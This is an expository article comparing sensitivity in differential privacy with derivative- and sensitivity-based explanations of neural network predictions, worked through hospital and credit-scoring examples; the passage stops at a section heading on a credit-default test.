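# Sensitivity-based explanations of neural network predictions and their relation to differential privacy

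## What sensitivity means in differential privacy and in explaining predictions

Sensitivity is the amount by which the output of a computation changes when one part of its input changes. The word has an exact meaning in differential privacy, a mathematical framework for publishing statistics about a group of people while limiting what anyone can learn about any one of them. There, the part that changes is a record, meaning one person's entry in a dataset, and the sensitivity of a statistic determines how much random noise its publisher must add. Researchers who study neural networks use the word for the effect of a feature, which is one component of a model's input, such as an applicant's income or a pixel in an image. They compute it to explain why a network gave a particular prediction. The two ideas look similar, but they developed separately.

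Differential privacy is widely used. According to Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025) in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, it was first deployed in a US Census Bureau tool that displays commuting patterns, and Google later used a variant to collect usage data from the Chrome browser. Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database* gives Apple's analysis of trending emojis as an everyday example. In March 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, published guidelines to help organisations judge software vendors' claims about differential privacy.

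### Neighbours and the epsilon inequality

Suppose a hospital holds a thousand patient records and publishes how many of the patients have diabetes. An outsider who already knows the diagnosis of 999 of them can work out the last one by subtraction. Removing names from the records does not help, because the leak comes from publishing the exact total. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), Dwork, McSherry and colleagues showed how much random noise a publisher must add to such an answer and gave a definition of privacy to check the noisy answer against.

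The definition compares neighbours, two datasets that differ in exactly one record. A randomised computation M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours x and y and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S].

Because x and y can swap places, the ratio of the two probabilities lies between e^−ε and e^ε. The publisher chooses ε, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1 the largest permitted ratio is about 1.105, and at ε = 1 it is about 2.72.

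Limiting the ratio to 2.72, at ε = 1, limits how accurately an attacker can guess from the output whether a certain person's record was in the data. According to Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, the attacker's false alarm rate plus e^ε times the miss rate must be at least 1. If the two rates are equal, each is at least 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27% at ε = 1 and 47.5% at ε = 0.1, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

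The guarantee covers only the difference that a person's own record makes. The journal version of *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with Alice, whom the attacker knows to be a smoker. A differentially private study may reveal that smoking is associated with lung disease, from which the attacker will conclude that Alice is at high risk. But the attacker would have drawn the same conclusion if Alice had stayed out of the study, so under this definition taking part did her almost no harm.

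Differential privacy bounds the ratio of probabilities because a mechanism can expose people's records even when the difference is small. Suppose a publisher picks one of n records at random and prints it in full. Replacing one record shifts the probability of any set of outputs by at most 1/n, but every run exposes somebody. A bound on the ratio rules this mechanism out, because a record that appears in one dataset and not in its neighbour has zero probability of being printed under the neighbour. Many applications use a looser definition that adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. The record-printing mechanism satisfies that definition at δ = 1/n, so a sensible δ has to be far smaller than 1/n.

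A deterministic computation gives each dataset a single output with probability 1, so it can satisfy the inequality only if that output is the same for every dataset.

### A count and a mean, with their noise

For a statistic f that returns a number, sensitivity is the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)| over all pairs of neighbours. Dwork and colleagues proved that noise from a Laplace distribution is enough if its scale λ equals the sensitivity divided by ε. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides, with density (1/2λ)·e^(−|z|/λ). Its standard deviation is √2·λ. (The 2006 text gives it as λ, and the journal version corrects the slip.)

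Suppose the hospital, where 312 of the 1,000 patients have diabetes, publishes its count with ε = 1. Adding or removing a record changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity and λ are both 1. The hospital publishes 312 plus the noise, perhaps 311.4 or 313.9, and about 95% of the time the published figure is within 3 of the true count. This is enough noise to satisfy the definition. If a neighbouring dataset has a true count of 311, the density of publishing a value t is ½·e^(−|t − 312|) for the hospital's data and ½·e^(−|t − 311|) for the neighbour. The two exponents differ by at most 1 for every t, so the ratio of the densities never exceeds e, as ε = 1 requires. At t = 312, for example, the densities are 0.5 and 0.184. This argument doesn't depend on the number of patients, so a count over a million patients would need the same noise.

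The sensitivity of a mean does depend on the number of records. Suppose each of n records holds a value between 0 and 1, and neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record. Replacing a record changes the sum by at most 1 and the mean by at most 1/n. With n = 1,000 and ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 0.001 and a standard deviation of about 0.0014. If the patients are a random sample from a larger population, the sampling error in a proportion near 0.312 is about 0.015, ten times as large, so the noise adds little to the total error. With ten records, the scale rises to 0.1, and the noise is about as large as the sampling error.

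The figure of 1/n assumes the replacement convention, which the 2006 paper used. In the journal version, neighbours differ by the addition or removal of a record, so n can change. Adding a 1 to a dataset that holds a single 0 moves the mean by a half, so a bound that holds for datasets of every size must be at least a half. NIST accordingly warns that averages are harder to bound than sums. The convention also affects histograms, though less severely. Adding a record changes one bar by 1, while replacing a record can lower one bar by 1 and raise another by 1, so the sensitivity is 1 under the first convention and 2 under the second. Anyone comparing two values of epsilon needs to know which convention each one uses.

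Sums are harder to handle because a single very large value can change them by any amount. In NIST's example of a coffee shop's sales, the analyst first caps the value of each latte sale at $10. One sale can then add at most $10 to the total, and the analyst can scale the noise to that amount. Setting the limit too high adds unnecessary noise, but setting it too low distorts the data. DP-SGD, a method for training neural networks privately, limits the influence of each training example in the same way.

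The epsilons of separate releases also add up. A hospital that publishes the count and the mean at ε = 1 each has a total ε of 2. If it answered the same question a hundred times with fresh noise, an attacker could average most of the noise away, and the total ε of 100 reflects this weaker privacy.

### Global, local and smooth sensitivity

The sensitivity that sets the noise in these two examples is global sensitivity, the worst case over all possible datasets. For some ordinary statistics it is very large. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011), the full version of a 2007 conference paper, uses the median as its example. Suppose a dataset has seven records with values between 0 and 100. If the values are 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100, the median is 0, but changing one of the zeros to 100 makes it 100. The global sensitivity is therefore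 the whole range, and noise on that scale makes the answer useless for every dataset, even one like 47, 48, 49, 50, 51, 52, 53, where changing one record moves the median by at most 1.

Local sensitivity is the largest change in the answer between one given dataset and its neighbours. For the tame dataset it is 1. Adding noise on the scale of the local sensitivity can leak information, because the amount of noise depends on the private data. Compare the dataset 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 with its neighbour 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100. Both have median 0. In the dataset with five zeros, no single change can move the median, so the local sensitivity is 0, the publisher adds no noise, and the answer is always exactly 0. In the neighbour, the local sensitivity is 100, and the answer is almost surely not 0. An observer who receives the answer 37.2 therefore knows that the data did not contain five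 zeros. The ratio of probabilities is infinite, so no choice of epsilon makes the release private.

Nissim and colleagues repair this by requiring that the noise level itself change slowly from one dataset to the next. Their smooth sensitivity of a dataset x is the maximum, over all datasets y, of

LS(y) · e^(−β·d(x, y)),

where LS(y) is the local sensitivity at y and d(x, y) is the number of records in which x and y differ. A dangerous dataset thus raises the noise level of everything near it, by an amount that fades with distance, and the levels of two neighbours never differ by more than a factor of e^β. With β = 0.1, the two datasets that the observer could tell apart get levels of 90.5 and 100 in place of 0 and 100.

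This method can add much less noise than global sensitivity does. For n values spread evenly between 0 and 1, Nissim and colleagues find noise on the order of 1/(ε²n), compared with 1/ε under the global method. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 0.001 compared with 1 when ε = 1 and n = 1,000. However, the noise level is harder to compute because it depends on a maximum over every possible dataset. Fast algorithms exist for the median, but for some functions the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

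Nissim and colleagues describe local sensitivity in passing as a discrete analogue of the largest partial derivative. This is where the mathematics of differential privacy comes closest to the methods for explaining neural networks.

### Explaining one prediction

Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to be able to explain why a model rejected a loan application. Here, explaining a prediction means stating which features of the applicant's input the output depends on, how strongly, and in which direction. The explanation describes the model as it is and does not establish whether the model is right about the applicant.

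A neural network is a function made of simple units arranged in layers. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) describes the basic kind, in which each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. Training searches for weights that make the network's predictions fit a set of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network computes each output from its input by arithmetic.

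For example, a toy network could compute a credit score from two features, an applicant's income a and debt b, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One unit computes h₁ = max(0, 2a − b), another computes h₂ = max(0, b − a), and the score is 0.5h₁ − h₂. For an applicant with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, h₁ is 0.8, h₂ is 0, and the score is 0.4.

The derivative of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes by a very small amount. To calculate it with the chain rule, one multiplies the weights and the slopes of the activation functions along each path from the feature to the output, then adds the products. For this applicant, the path from income through h₁ contributes 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1, and the path through h₂ contributes nothing because that unit's activation function is flat at this input. The derivative for income is therefore 1, and the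 same calculation gives −0.5 for debt, so a small increase in debt lowers the score half as fast as a small increase in income raises it.

Horel and colleagues justify using derivatives as explanations by the first-order Taylor expansion. For small changes to a given input, the change in a differentiable function is approximately the sum, over all features, of the derivative with respect to each feature times the change in that feature. The approximation can be inaccurate for larger changes. If the applicant's debt rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the derivative predicts a fall of 0.2 in the score, but the score actually falls by 0.4 because h₂ switches on along the way.

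Feature sensitivity follows differential privacy more literally by measuring the largest change in the score that a feature can cause. With debt held at 0.4, moving this applicant's income anywhere between 0 and 1 changes the score by at most 0.8. With income held at 0.6, moving the debt changes it by at most 0.7. These are local values for one applicant, and the global values over all possible applicants are 1.5 for income and 1 for debt. The derivatives make income look twice as important as debt for this applicant, while the local feature sensitivities make the two look nearly equal. Both results are correct, because derivatives measure the effect of small changes and feature sensitivities measure the largest effect a feature can have.

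Sensitivity also depends on which output is measured. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) explains a two-way classification by the derivatives of the positive class's probability with respect to each feature. Features with large derivatives, positive or negative, are the ones that influence the decision. If a classifier returns only a label, its output is flat everywhere except at the boundary where the label changes, so the paper first fits a smooth estimate of the probability.

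### Two lines of descent

Sensitivity analysis of neural networks is about a decade older than differential privacy. Engelbrecht, Cloete and Zurada (1995) used it in *Determining the Significance of Input Parameters using Sensitivity Analysis* to judge which inputs matter. Pizarroso and colleagues cite that paper among several from the 1990s that relied on partial derivatives, some of them to find and prune irrelevant inputs. In October 2005, some months before the first differential privacy paper, *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing Artificial Neural Networks* defined a network's sensitivity to an input variable as the sum of its squared partial derivatives over a dataset. The explanation vectors of 2009 and the scores of Horel and colleagues also use these partial derivatives. Horel and colleagues presented their scores at a workshop with both explainability and privacy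 in its title, but did not use differential privacy.

Work on sensitivity in privacy began with statistical databases. In 2006, Dwork and colleagues built on a 2003 result by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, who showed that an attacker can reconstruct almost an entire database from enough sufficiently accurate answers. Earlier methods protected only sums, and Dwork and colleagues used sensitivity to extend them to other functions. Nissim and colleagues introduced local sensitivity, citing a precedent from probability theory.

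Both lines of work use the same mathematics. Dwork and colleagues observe that a bound on sensitivity is a Lipschitz condition, a cap on the ratio of change in output to change in input, and one can place the same cap on a neural network. A training record affects a prediction through the weights, since a network trained without that record would have slightly different ones, whereas a feature affects it with the weights fixed. The purposes also differ. A publisher of statistics computes sensitivity to hide an influence and has to allow for the worst case, while someone explaining a prediction wants to show an influence, usually at a single input. A small feature sensitivity does not make a network private, because an ordinary trained network is deterministic and cannot satisfy the epsilon inequality without added randomness.

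A few works borrow from differential privacy. *Partial sensitivity analysis in differential privacy* (Müller, Ziller and colleagues, 2021) divides the quantity that determines one person's privacy loss among that person's features, and a later measure, Privacy Loss-Input Susceptibility (PLIS), has the same purpose. PixelDP, a defence against doctored images, treats the pixels of a picture somewhat like the records of a dataset and adds noise inside the network, so that the privacy inequality limits how much a small change to the picture can alter the prediction. Quantitative Input Influence scores features by replacing their values at random, and borrows a method from differential privacy for publishing those scores with noise. Counterfactual credit attribution adapts the comparison of neighbouring datasets to determine which sources a model's output should credit.

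### Other uses of the word

In the literature on explanations, "sensitivity" has several more meanings, most of which concern attributions, lists that give each feature a share in an output. One meaning is an axiom that if an input differs from a chosen reference input in a single feature, and the outputs also differ, that feature must receive a nonzero share. A companion axiom gives a zero share to any feature on which the function does not depend. Derivatives are also called sensitivities, but they can violate the first axiom. For example, suppose a credit score rises with income up to 0.8 and is flat beyond that. For an applicant with an income of 0.9, the derivative is zero, even though the score is well above that of a reference applicant who differs only in having no income.

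An attribution satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, the scores of those features add up to the change in output from setting them to their reference values. Max-sensitivity instead measures how stable an explanation is. It is the largest change in the explanation's scores, rather than in the prediction, when the input moves a short distance.

Finally, "sensitive" has an everyday meaning, which applies to private data such as a person's diagnosis or religion. Müller and colleagues also use the word this way when they say that people may regard some of their attributes as more sensitive than others. This meaning can differ completely from the mathematical ones. For example, a loan model that ignores an applicant's religion has zero feature sensitivity to it, however private the applicant considers it.

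## Setting up the question: which input, which change, which output

The feature sensitivities of a trained network depend on what counts as one feature, which values it may take, which output to measure, and whether to report the largest change or a typical one. Two analysts who make these choices differently can rank the same network's features in different orders, even if both compute the sensitivities correctly.

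### From records to features

Let f be the model's output and x one input, such as the data of one loan applicant. The local feature sensitivity of feature i at x is

LSᵢ(x) = max |f(x′) − f(x)|,

where the maximum runs over all permitted inputs x′ that agree with x in every feature except i. The global feature sensitivity is the largest local value at any permitted input:

GSᵢ = max over x of LSᵢ(x).

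These formulas are the same as those of differential privacy, except that each feature keeps its own sensitivity. Differential privacy also takes the maximum over the records, so a statistic has a single global sensitivity. Separate values for each record would add nothing for a count or a mean, because those statistics treat all records alike and every record has the same global sensitivity. A model usually treats its features differently, and an explanation has to show those differences.

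*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) was an early move from comparing datasets to comparing single inputs, in this case the individuals a classifier judges. It requires that the outcome probabilities for two individuals differ by no more than a chosen measure of how dissimilar the two are. If the "individuals" are datasets and the measure is ε times the number of records found in only one of them, this requirement is exactly ε-differential privacy.

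As an example, suppose a lender's model computes a credit score from income x₁, savings x₂ and tenure x₃, the time in the current job. All three run from 0 to 1, and the score is

f(x) = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2) + 0.5x₃.

Income and savings affect the score only if 2x₁ + x₂ is above 2. For an applicant with x = (0.4, 0.6, 0.5), this sum is 1.4, so the score comes from tenure alone and equals 0.25. Raising her income to 1 would raise the score to 0.85, so income has a local feature sensitivity of 0.6. Raising her savings to 1 would bring 2x₁ + x₂ only to 1.8, so savings have a local feature sensitivity of 0. Moving her tenure to 0 or to 1 would change the score by 0.25.

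The global values are larger. For someone with savings of 1, moving income from 0 to 1 raises the score by 1, and moving savings from 0 to 1 does the same for someone with an income of 1. Tenure can change anyone's score by at most 0.5. The local feature sensitivities are therefore (0.6, 0, 0.25) and the global ones are (1, 1, 0.5).

### What counts as one input

In a table, a feature is usually a column, but the number of columns depends on the encoding. One-hot encoding gives every category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a classifier on US census data with 12 features, which one-hot encoding turned into 106 columns. An explanation over those columns would have given occupation 15 scores, so Patel computed explanations over the 12 original features.

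Splitting a feature into several columns can also produce odd explanations. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical model with one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker". An explanation may give two reasons for a patient's low cancer risk, that he is a non-smoker and that he is not a smoker, or it may give all the weight to one column. Hwang and colleagues add up the scores of a feature's columns to find its total effect.

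No two valid inputs differ in only one of the two columns. If only valid inputs count, each column therefore has a sensitivity of zero, even in a model that relies heavily on smoking, and adding the two sensitivities also gives zero. The analyst has to treat the two columns as one feature and change them together.

For images, the unit can be a pixel or a larger patch. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) compares the two for a handwritten 2. Methods that divide the picture into a few segments would select the ones containing the white strokes. The paper's pixel-level explanation also includes some black background pixels, because whitening them could turn the 2 into a 0 or a 3. For text, the natural unit is a word.

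A larger unit can affect the output more than its parts do separately. If the lender's analyst treats income and savings as a single feature, "finances", the applicant's score can rise from 0.25 to 1.25. The local sensitivity of finances is then 1, although the local sensitivity of income alone is 0.6 and that of savings alone is 0.

Privacy researchers face a similar choice of unit. According to *Element Level Differential Privacy* (2019), protecting single events gives people only limited privacy, while protecting everything a user contributes may be too strict for practical use. The paper proposes protecting "elements" of intermediate size. In *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022), Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues protect single attributes, so neighbouring datasets differ in one attribute of one person's record. This is the closest privacy counterpart to changing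 one feature, though the output is still a result computed from everybody's data, not a prediction about one person.

### What the feature may change to

A publisher of private statistics has to account for every possible record, but someone explaining a prediction can choose whether to vary a feature over its full range or only within a small interval around its current value. Wu and colleagues let each pixel change by at most a fixed amount, and argue that explanations that allow unlimited changes may be too coarse to be useful. They also describe earlier work on text in which a word could be replaced only by one of its k closest alternatives.

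In the lender's model, this choice determines which feature ranks first. Suppose each feature may move by at most r from its present value. Up to r = 0.3, income has no effect on the applicant's score, because 2x₁ + x₂ does not exceed 2. Tenure has a sensitivity of 0.5r and leads until r = 0.4, where both sensitivities equal 0.2, and income leads after that. Income is therefore the most important feature for this applicant only if it could realistically rise by more than 0.4.

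Grouping values into ranges also limits the permitted changes. Suppose the lender records only whether income is in the lower or upper half of the scale, and gives the model the midpoint of that half, 0.25 or 0.75. The applicant's income becomes 0.25 and her score stays the same. Moving her to the upper half raises the score by only 0.1. The sensitivity of income has dropped from 0.6 to 0.1, below that of tenure, although the model has not changed.

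Hwang and colleagues observed the same kind of effect with SHAP, a popular method that replaces features, alone and in combination, with values from other examples and averages the resulting changes in the output. When they grouped age into 12 ranges of equal width and kept the model fixed, the weight of age in one person's explanation fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from the most important feature to the fifth. In other tests, merging White people with Asian or Black people into one category reduced the importance of race to nearly zero. A lender could use such groupings to hide its reliance on a protected attribute.

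Patel's results are milder. Grouping age into 3, 5 or 10 ranges changed its SHAP score by more than the method's random variation in all six settings, but the order of the features hardly changed (the median rank correlation was above 0.979). The two studies used different data and models, so the size of the effect probably varies from case to case.

Patel also proves that using SHAP on the grouped version gives exactly the same result as using it on the original model after replacing the ages of the person and the people they are compared with by the midpoints of their ranges. In one setting, the top range ran from 44 to 90, so the explanation for a 45-year-old was an explanation for an otherwise identical 67-year-old.

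Changing one feature while holding the others fixed can also produce combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The network still computes an output for such an input, but nothing in its training data shows whether that output is sensible. Excluding impossible combinations avoids the problem but makes sensitivities harder to add up.

### Which output to measure

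A network that sorts inputs into classes usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_c = e^(z_c) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)).

An analyst can measure the change in a logit, in a probability or in the predicted label. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

Logits contain information that has no bearing on the prediction. Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A feature that raises all logits equally therefore has no effect on the prediction, even though the derivative of each logit with respect to it can be large. Two training runs could produce networks that give identical probabilities around an input but have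 very different logit derivatives.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. The experiment altered an image classifier so that every logit depended strongly on one corner of an internal layer. This left the probabilities and the heatmaps computed from them unchanged, but badly distorted the heatmaps computed from logits.

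Probabilities have a different drawback. They flatten out near 0 and 1. With two classes, raising the difference between the logits from 0 to 2 lifts the probability from 0.5 to 0.88, while raising it from 5 to 7 lifts it only from 0.993 to 0.999. Derivatives of the probability are therefore close to zero when the network is confident. Lerma and Lucas generally recommend probabilities, but suggest logits for methods that have trouble with vanishing derivatives.

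Choosing probability instead of logits as the output can reverse a ranking of feature sensitivities. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 0.99 probability of repaying a loan, which corresponds to a logit difference of 4.6. A change in her income could raise this difference by up to 3, and a change in her debt could lower it by up to 2. Income therefore has the larger sensitivity in logits, but debt has the larger sensitivity in probability, because income can raise the probability by less than 0.01 while debt can lower it by 0.06.

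*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives how the choice affects Grad-CAM, a common method for making heatmaps from derivatives. The heatmap for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes. It therefore shows what favours the class over the others, rather than simply what raises its logit. An image region that raises the logits of "dog" and "cat" equally would stand out in the logit heatmap for "dog" but could disappear from the probability heatmap.

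*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that attribution methods often leave unclear which output they use, and finds that the performance of gradient-based methods varies considerably between logits and probabilities.

For a label, sensitivity is 1 if changing the feature can alter the label and 0 otherwise. If the lender approves scores of 0.6 or more, the applicant could win approval by changing only her income, but not by changing only her savings or only her tenure, so the label sensitivities are (1, 0, 0). She can see directly from these which feature could change the decision on its own, but not that a longer tenure could raise her score to 0.5, close to the threshold.

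### The largest change or a typical one

The gradient, the list of derivatives for all the features, is (0, 0, 0.5) at the applicant's input. The first two derivatives are zero because small changes in income and savings leave 2x₁ + x₂ far from 2.

One can combine the gradients at many inputs to describe the model's typical behaviour. The root-mean-square gradient does this by squaring each derivative, averaging the squares over the inputs and taking the square root. If inputs are spread uniformly over the permitted range, 2x₁ + x₂ is above 2 for a quarter of them. In that quarter the derivative is 2 for income and 1 for savings, and elsewhere both are 0. The root-mean-square values are therefore √(¼ · 4) = 1 for income and √(¼ · 1) = 0.5 for savings. Tenure has a derivative of 0.5 everywhere, so its root-mean-square value is also 0.5.

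| Score | Income | Savings | Tenure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at x | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | The effect of a very small change for this applicant |
| Local feature sensitivity at x | 0.6 | 0 | 0.25 | The largest effect of changing the feature for this applicant |
| Global feature sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | The largest effect of changing the feature for any applicant |
| Root-mean-square gradient | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The typical effect of a small change across applicants |

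All four scores are correct, but each ranks the features differently. An applicant who wants to know which small improvement would help can use the gradient, which points to tenure. If she wants to know which single change could help most, the local feature sensitivity points to income. A regulator checking whether savings can ever make a large difference needs the global value. A developer who wants to know which features the model relies on most across customers would use the root-mean-square gradient.

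"Typical" also depends on which inputs are averaged. If no real applicant had 2x₁ + x₂ above 2, the root-mean-square gradient over real applicants would be (0, 0, 0.5), while the global sensitivities over the full range would stay at (1, 1, 0.5). The method of averaging matters too. Under uniform inputs, the plain average of the absolute derivatives is (0.5, 0.25, 0.5), which puts tenure level with income. The root-mean-square separates them because squaring gives extra weight to the few inputs where the model is steep. One can also average the effects of random replacements instead of derivatives.

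One can also measure how common large changes are. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) do this for models made of many decision trees in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*. They call a model sensitive to a set of features if two inputs that differ only in those features can receive outputs more than a chosen distance apart. Earlier tools searched for one such pair. Naik and colleagues argue that a single pair may reveal little about the model as a whole, so their tool estimates how many regions of the input space contain inputs for which such a change is possible. The number of regions is finite because the trees divide the input space into a limited number of pieces, each with a single output. In the lender's model, savings have a global sensitivity of 1 but can affect the score only where income is above 0.5, which is half of the input space.

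### Adding up sensitivities

The global feature sensitivities also limit what can happen when several features change at once. To get from an input x to another input y, replace the first feature of x with its value in y, then the second, and so on. Each step changes only one feature, so step i changes the output by at most GSᵢ. The total change cannot be larger than the sum of the changes at the individual steps, and therefore

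|f(y) − f(x)| ≤ GS₁ + GS₂ + … + GS_d,

where d is the number of features. Features with the same value in x and y can be left out of the sum. For the lender's model the limit is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The scores actually run from 0 to 1.5, so the limit is valid but loose.

Local feature sensitivities give no such limit. The applicant's add up to 0.85, but moving all three of her features to 1 raises her score by 1.25. In the step-by-step calculation, income adds 0.6, savings add 0.4 and tenure adds 0.25. Her savings have a local sensitivity of 0 only while her income is 0.4, and by the time they change, her income is already 1. The extra 0.4 is an interaction, an effect that appears only when income and savings both change.

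Judging each feature's relevance separately can miss interactions of this kind. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues set a pixel aside as irrelevant only after proving that changing it together with all the pixels already set aside cannot alter the prediction.

The summing argument requires every intermediate input to be permitted. For example, changing the two smoking columns from smoker to non-smoker one at a time passes through an invalid input, so their sensitivities of zero do not bound the effect of changing both.

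In differential privacy, the same step-by-step argument covers groups of people. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues, 2022) uses it to show that a statistic's values on two datasets k changes apart differ by at most k times its global sensitivity. Group privacy applies the same argument to probabilities. Each change multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε). A group of ten at ε = 0.1 therefore has the same guarantee as one person at ε = 1. If the guarantee also has a δ, it is multiplied by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is about 16 for this group (*Tight Bounds for Differentially Private Anonymized Histograms*, 2021).

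*Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) uses the add-or-remove convention, under which replacing one person's record counts as changing a group of two. The argument also applies to attributes. Ghazi and colleagues show that a guarantee of ε₀ for each attribute implies a guarantee of dε₀ for a whole record with d attributes. They note that dε₀ may overstate the privacy loss, much as 2.5 overstates the range of the lender's scores.

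Probability theory uses the same limits in McDiarmid's inequality, which dates from 1989. It applies to any function that satisfies a bounded-differences condition, meaning that changing argument i alone never changes the output by more than a constant cᵢ. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) states the condition with a separate constant for each argument, and the smallest constants that satisfy it are the global feature sensitivities. If the arguments are random and independent of one another, then

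Pr[|f − average of f| ≥ t] ≤ 2 · exp(−2t² / (c₁² + … + c_d²)).

The connection with privacy is close. *Subgaussian Tail Bounds via Stability Arguments* (Steinke and Ullman, 2017) states the inequality for functions of a given "sensitivity" and proves it with a technique from differential privacy.

McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability that the output is far from its expected value, while the summing argument bounds the largest possible change in the output. For example, in the mean of 1,000 independent values between 0 and 1, each value has a sensitivity of 0.001. The summing argument therefore shows only that the mean can change by at most 1 if all the values change. By McDiarmid's inequality, the probability that the mean differs from its expected value by 0.05 or more is at most about 1.3%.

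The inequality is much less informative about a model with a few influential features. If the lender's applicants are spread uniformly, the average score is 1/3. The inequality then limits the chance that a score differs from the average by at least 1 to 82%, while the true chance is 1 in 1,296. The inequality also requires independent features, but income and savings are usually correlated.

### A worst-case guarantee and an explanation

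A publisher needs only the largest sensitivity to set the noise. *Privacy-preserving Learning via Deep Net Pruning* (2020), for example, bounds the sensitivity of a single network layer to a change in one entry of the input. The proof first bounds the effect of the changed entry by the sum of the absolute weights attached to it. It then replaces this with a single bound that, with high probability, holds for every entry. This discards the separate bounds, which could have given a rough ranking of the entries. An explanation would need such a ranking, but the privacy argument does not.

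If the publisher overestimates the sensitivity, the privacy guarantee still holds, but the answer is less accurate, because doubling the estimate doubles the noise. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that, with Laplace noise, any underestimate breaks the guarantee. If the true sensitivity is five times the estimate, a mechanism designed for ε = 1 provides only ε = 5, and the largest permitted ratio of probabilities rises from 2.72 to 148. Casacuberta and colleagues also found underestimates in essentially all the differential privacy software they examined, and supplied corrections. The underestimates arise because rounding and overflow in computer arithmetic can let one record change a sum by far more than the theory assumes.

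Overestimating a sensitivity can make an explanation as misleading as underestimating it. The global sensitivities to income, savings and tenure, (1, 1, 0.5), are valid upper limits on the applicant's local sensitivities, (0.6, 0, 0.25). But using them to explain her score would rank savings equal to income, even though no change in her savings alone could affect her score. Overestimating every value by the same factor would preserve the ranking, but here income is too high by a factor of 1.7 and tenure by a factor of 2, while savings should be zero.

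Even for privacy, the worst case can be too pessimistic about a particular person. Müller and colleagues make this point in support of individual accounting, which computes each person's privacy loss from that person's own data. Conversely, an explanation sometimes needs a worst-case limit. If a feature's global sensitivity is zero, or an upper limit on it is zero, then changing that feature alone does not change the model's output for any permitted input, a fact that no number of explanations of individual predictions could establish.

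## Scoring features by derivatives

Finding a feature sensitivity can require running the network on every value the feature may take. Derivatives take much less computation. The software that computes derivatives of the network's error with respect to its weights during training can also compute the derivatives of the output with respect to all the features, in a single backward pass through the layers from output to input. Horel and colleagues gave this as one reason for basing explanations on derivatives, and defined one score for a whole model and another for a single prediction.

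### A score for the model and a score for a prediction

The global score of feature j is its root-mean-square derivative over the n training examples, expressed as a percentage of the total for all features:

λⱼ = (100/C) · √((1/n) · Σᵢ (∂f(xⁱ)/∂xⱼ)²).

The constant C makes the scores add up to 100, and squaring keeps positive and negative derivatives from cancelling. The local score at one input x⁰ is

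λⱼ⁰ = (100/C) · (∂f(x⁰)/∂xⱼ)²,

with a C of its own. The local formula has no square root. If one feature always has twice the derivative of another, it gets twice the global score but four times the local score. Both formulas also discard the sign, so an applicant can learn that her debt matters but not whether more debt would help or hurt her.

Horel and colleagues tested the global score on simulated data from the formula

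Y = cos X₁ + sin X₂ + 2X₃ + X₄ + X₅/100 + noise.

They drew 10,000 observations with independent standard normal features and trained a network with two hidden layers on 85% of them. The network's mean squared error on the rest was 0.0127, not far above the noise variance of 0.01.

The correct scores follow from the formula. The derivative of cos X₁ is −sin X₁, and for a standard normal feature the mean of its square is (1 − e^−2)/2, or 0.432. For sin X₂ it is (1 + e^−2)/2, or 0.568. The other derivatives are constant. Each feature's global share is the square root of its mean squared derivative divided by the sum of these roots, 4.42. The table compares the global shares with the local shares at the point where every feature is zero.

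| Term | Root-mean-square derivative | Global share | Derivative at zero | Local share at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos X₁ | 0.658 | 14.9% | 0 | 0% |
| sin X₂ | 0.753 | 17.0% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 2X₃ | 2 | 45.2% | 2 | 66.7% |
| X₄ | 1 | 22.6% | 1 | 16.7% |
| X₅/100 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 0.002% |

The network's scores fit this pattern. X₃ scored about twice as high as X₄, X₁ and X₂ scored roughly the same, and X₅ was negligible. This match is informative because a network can predict accurately and still have the wrong slopes. However, the test was easy because the features were independent, were on the same scale, and did not interact.

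### The credit-default test

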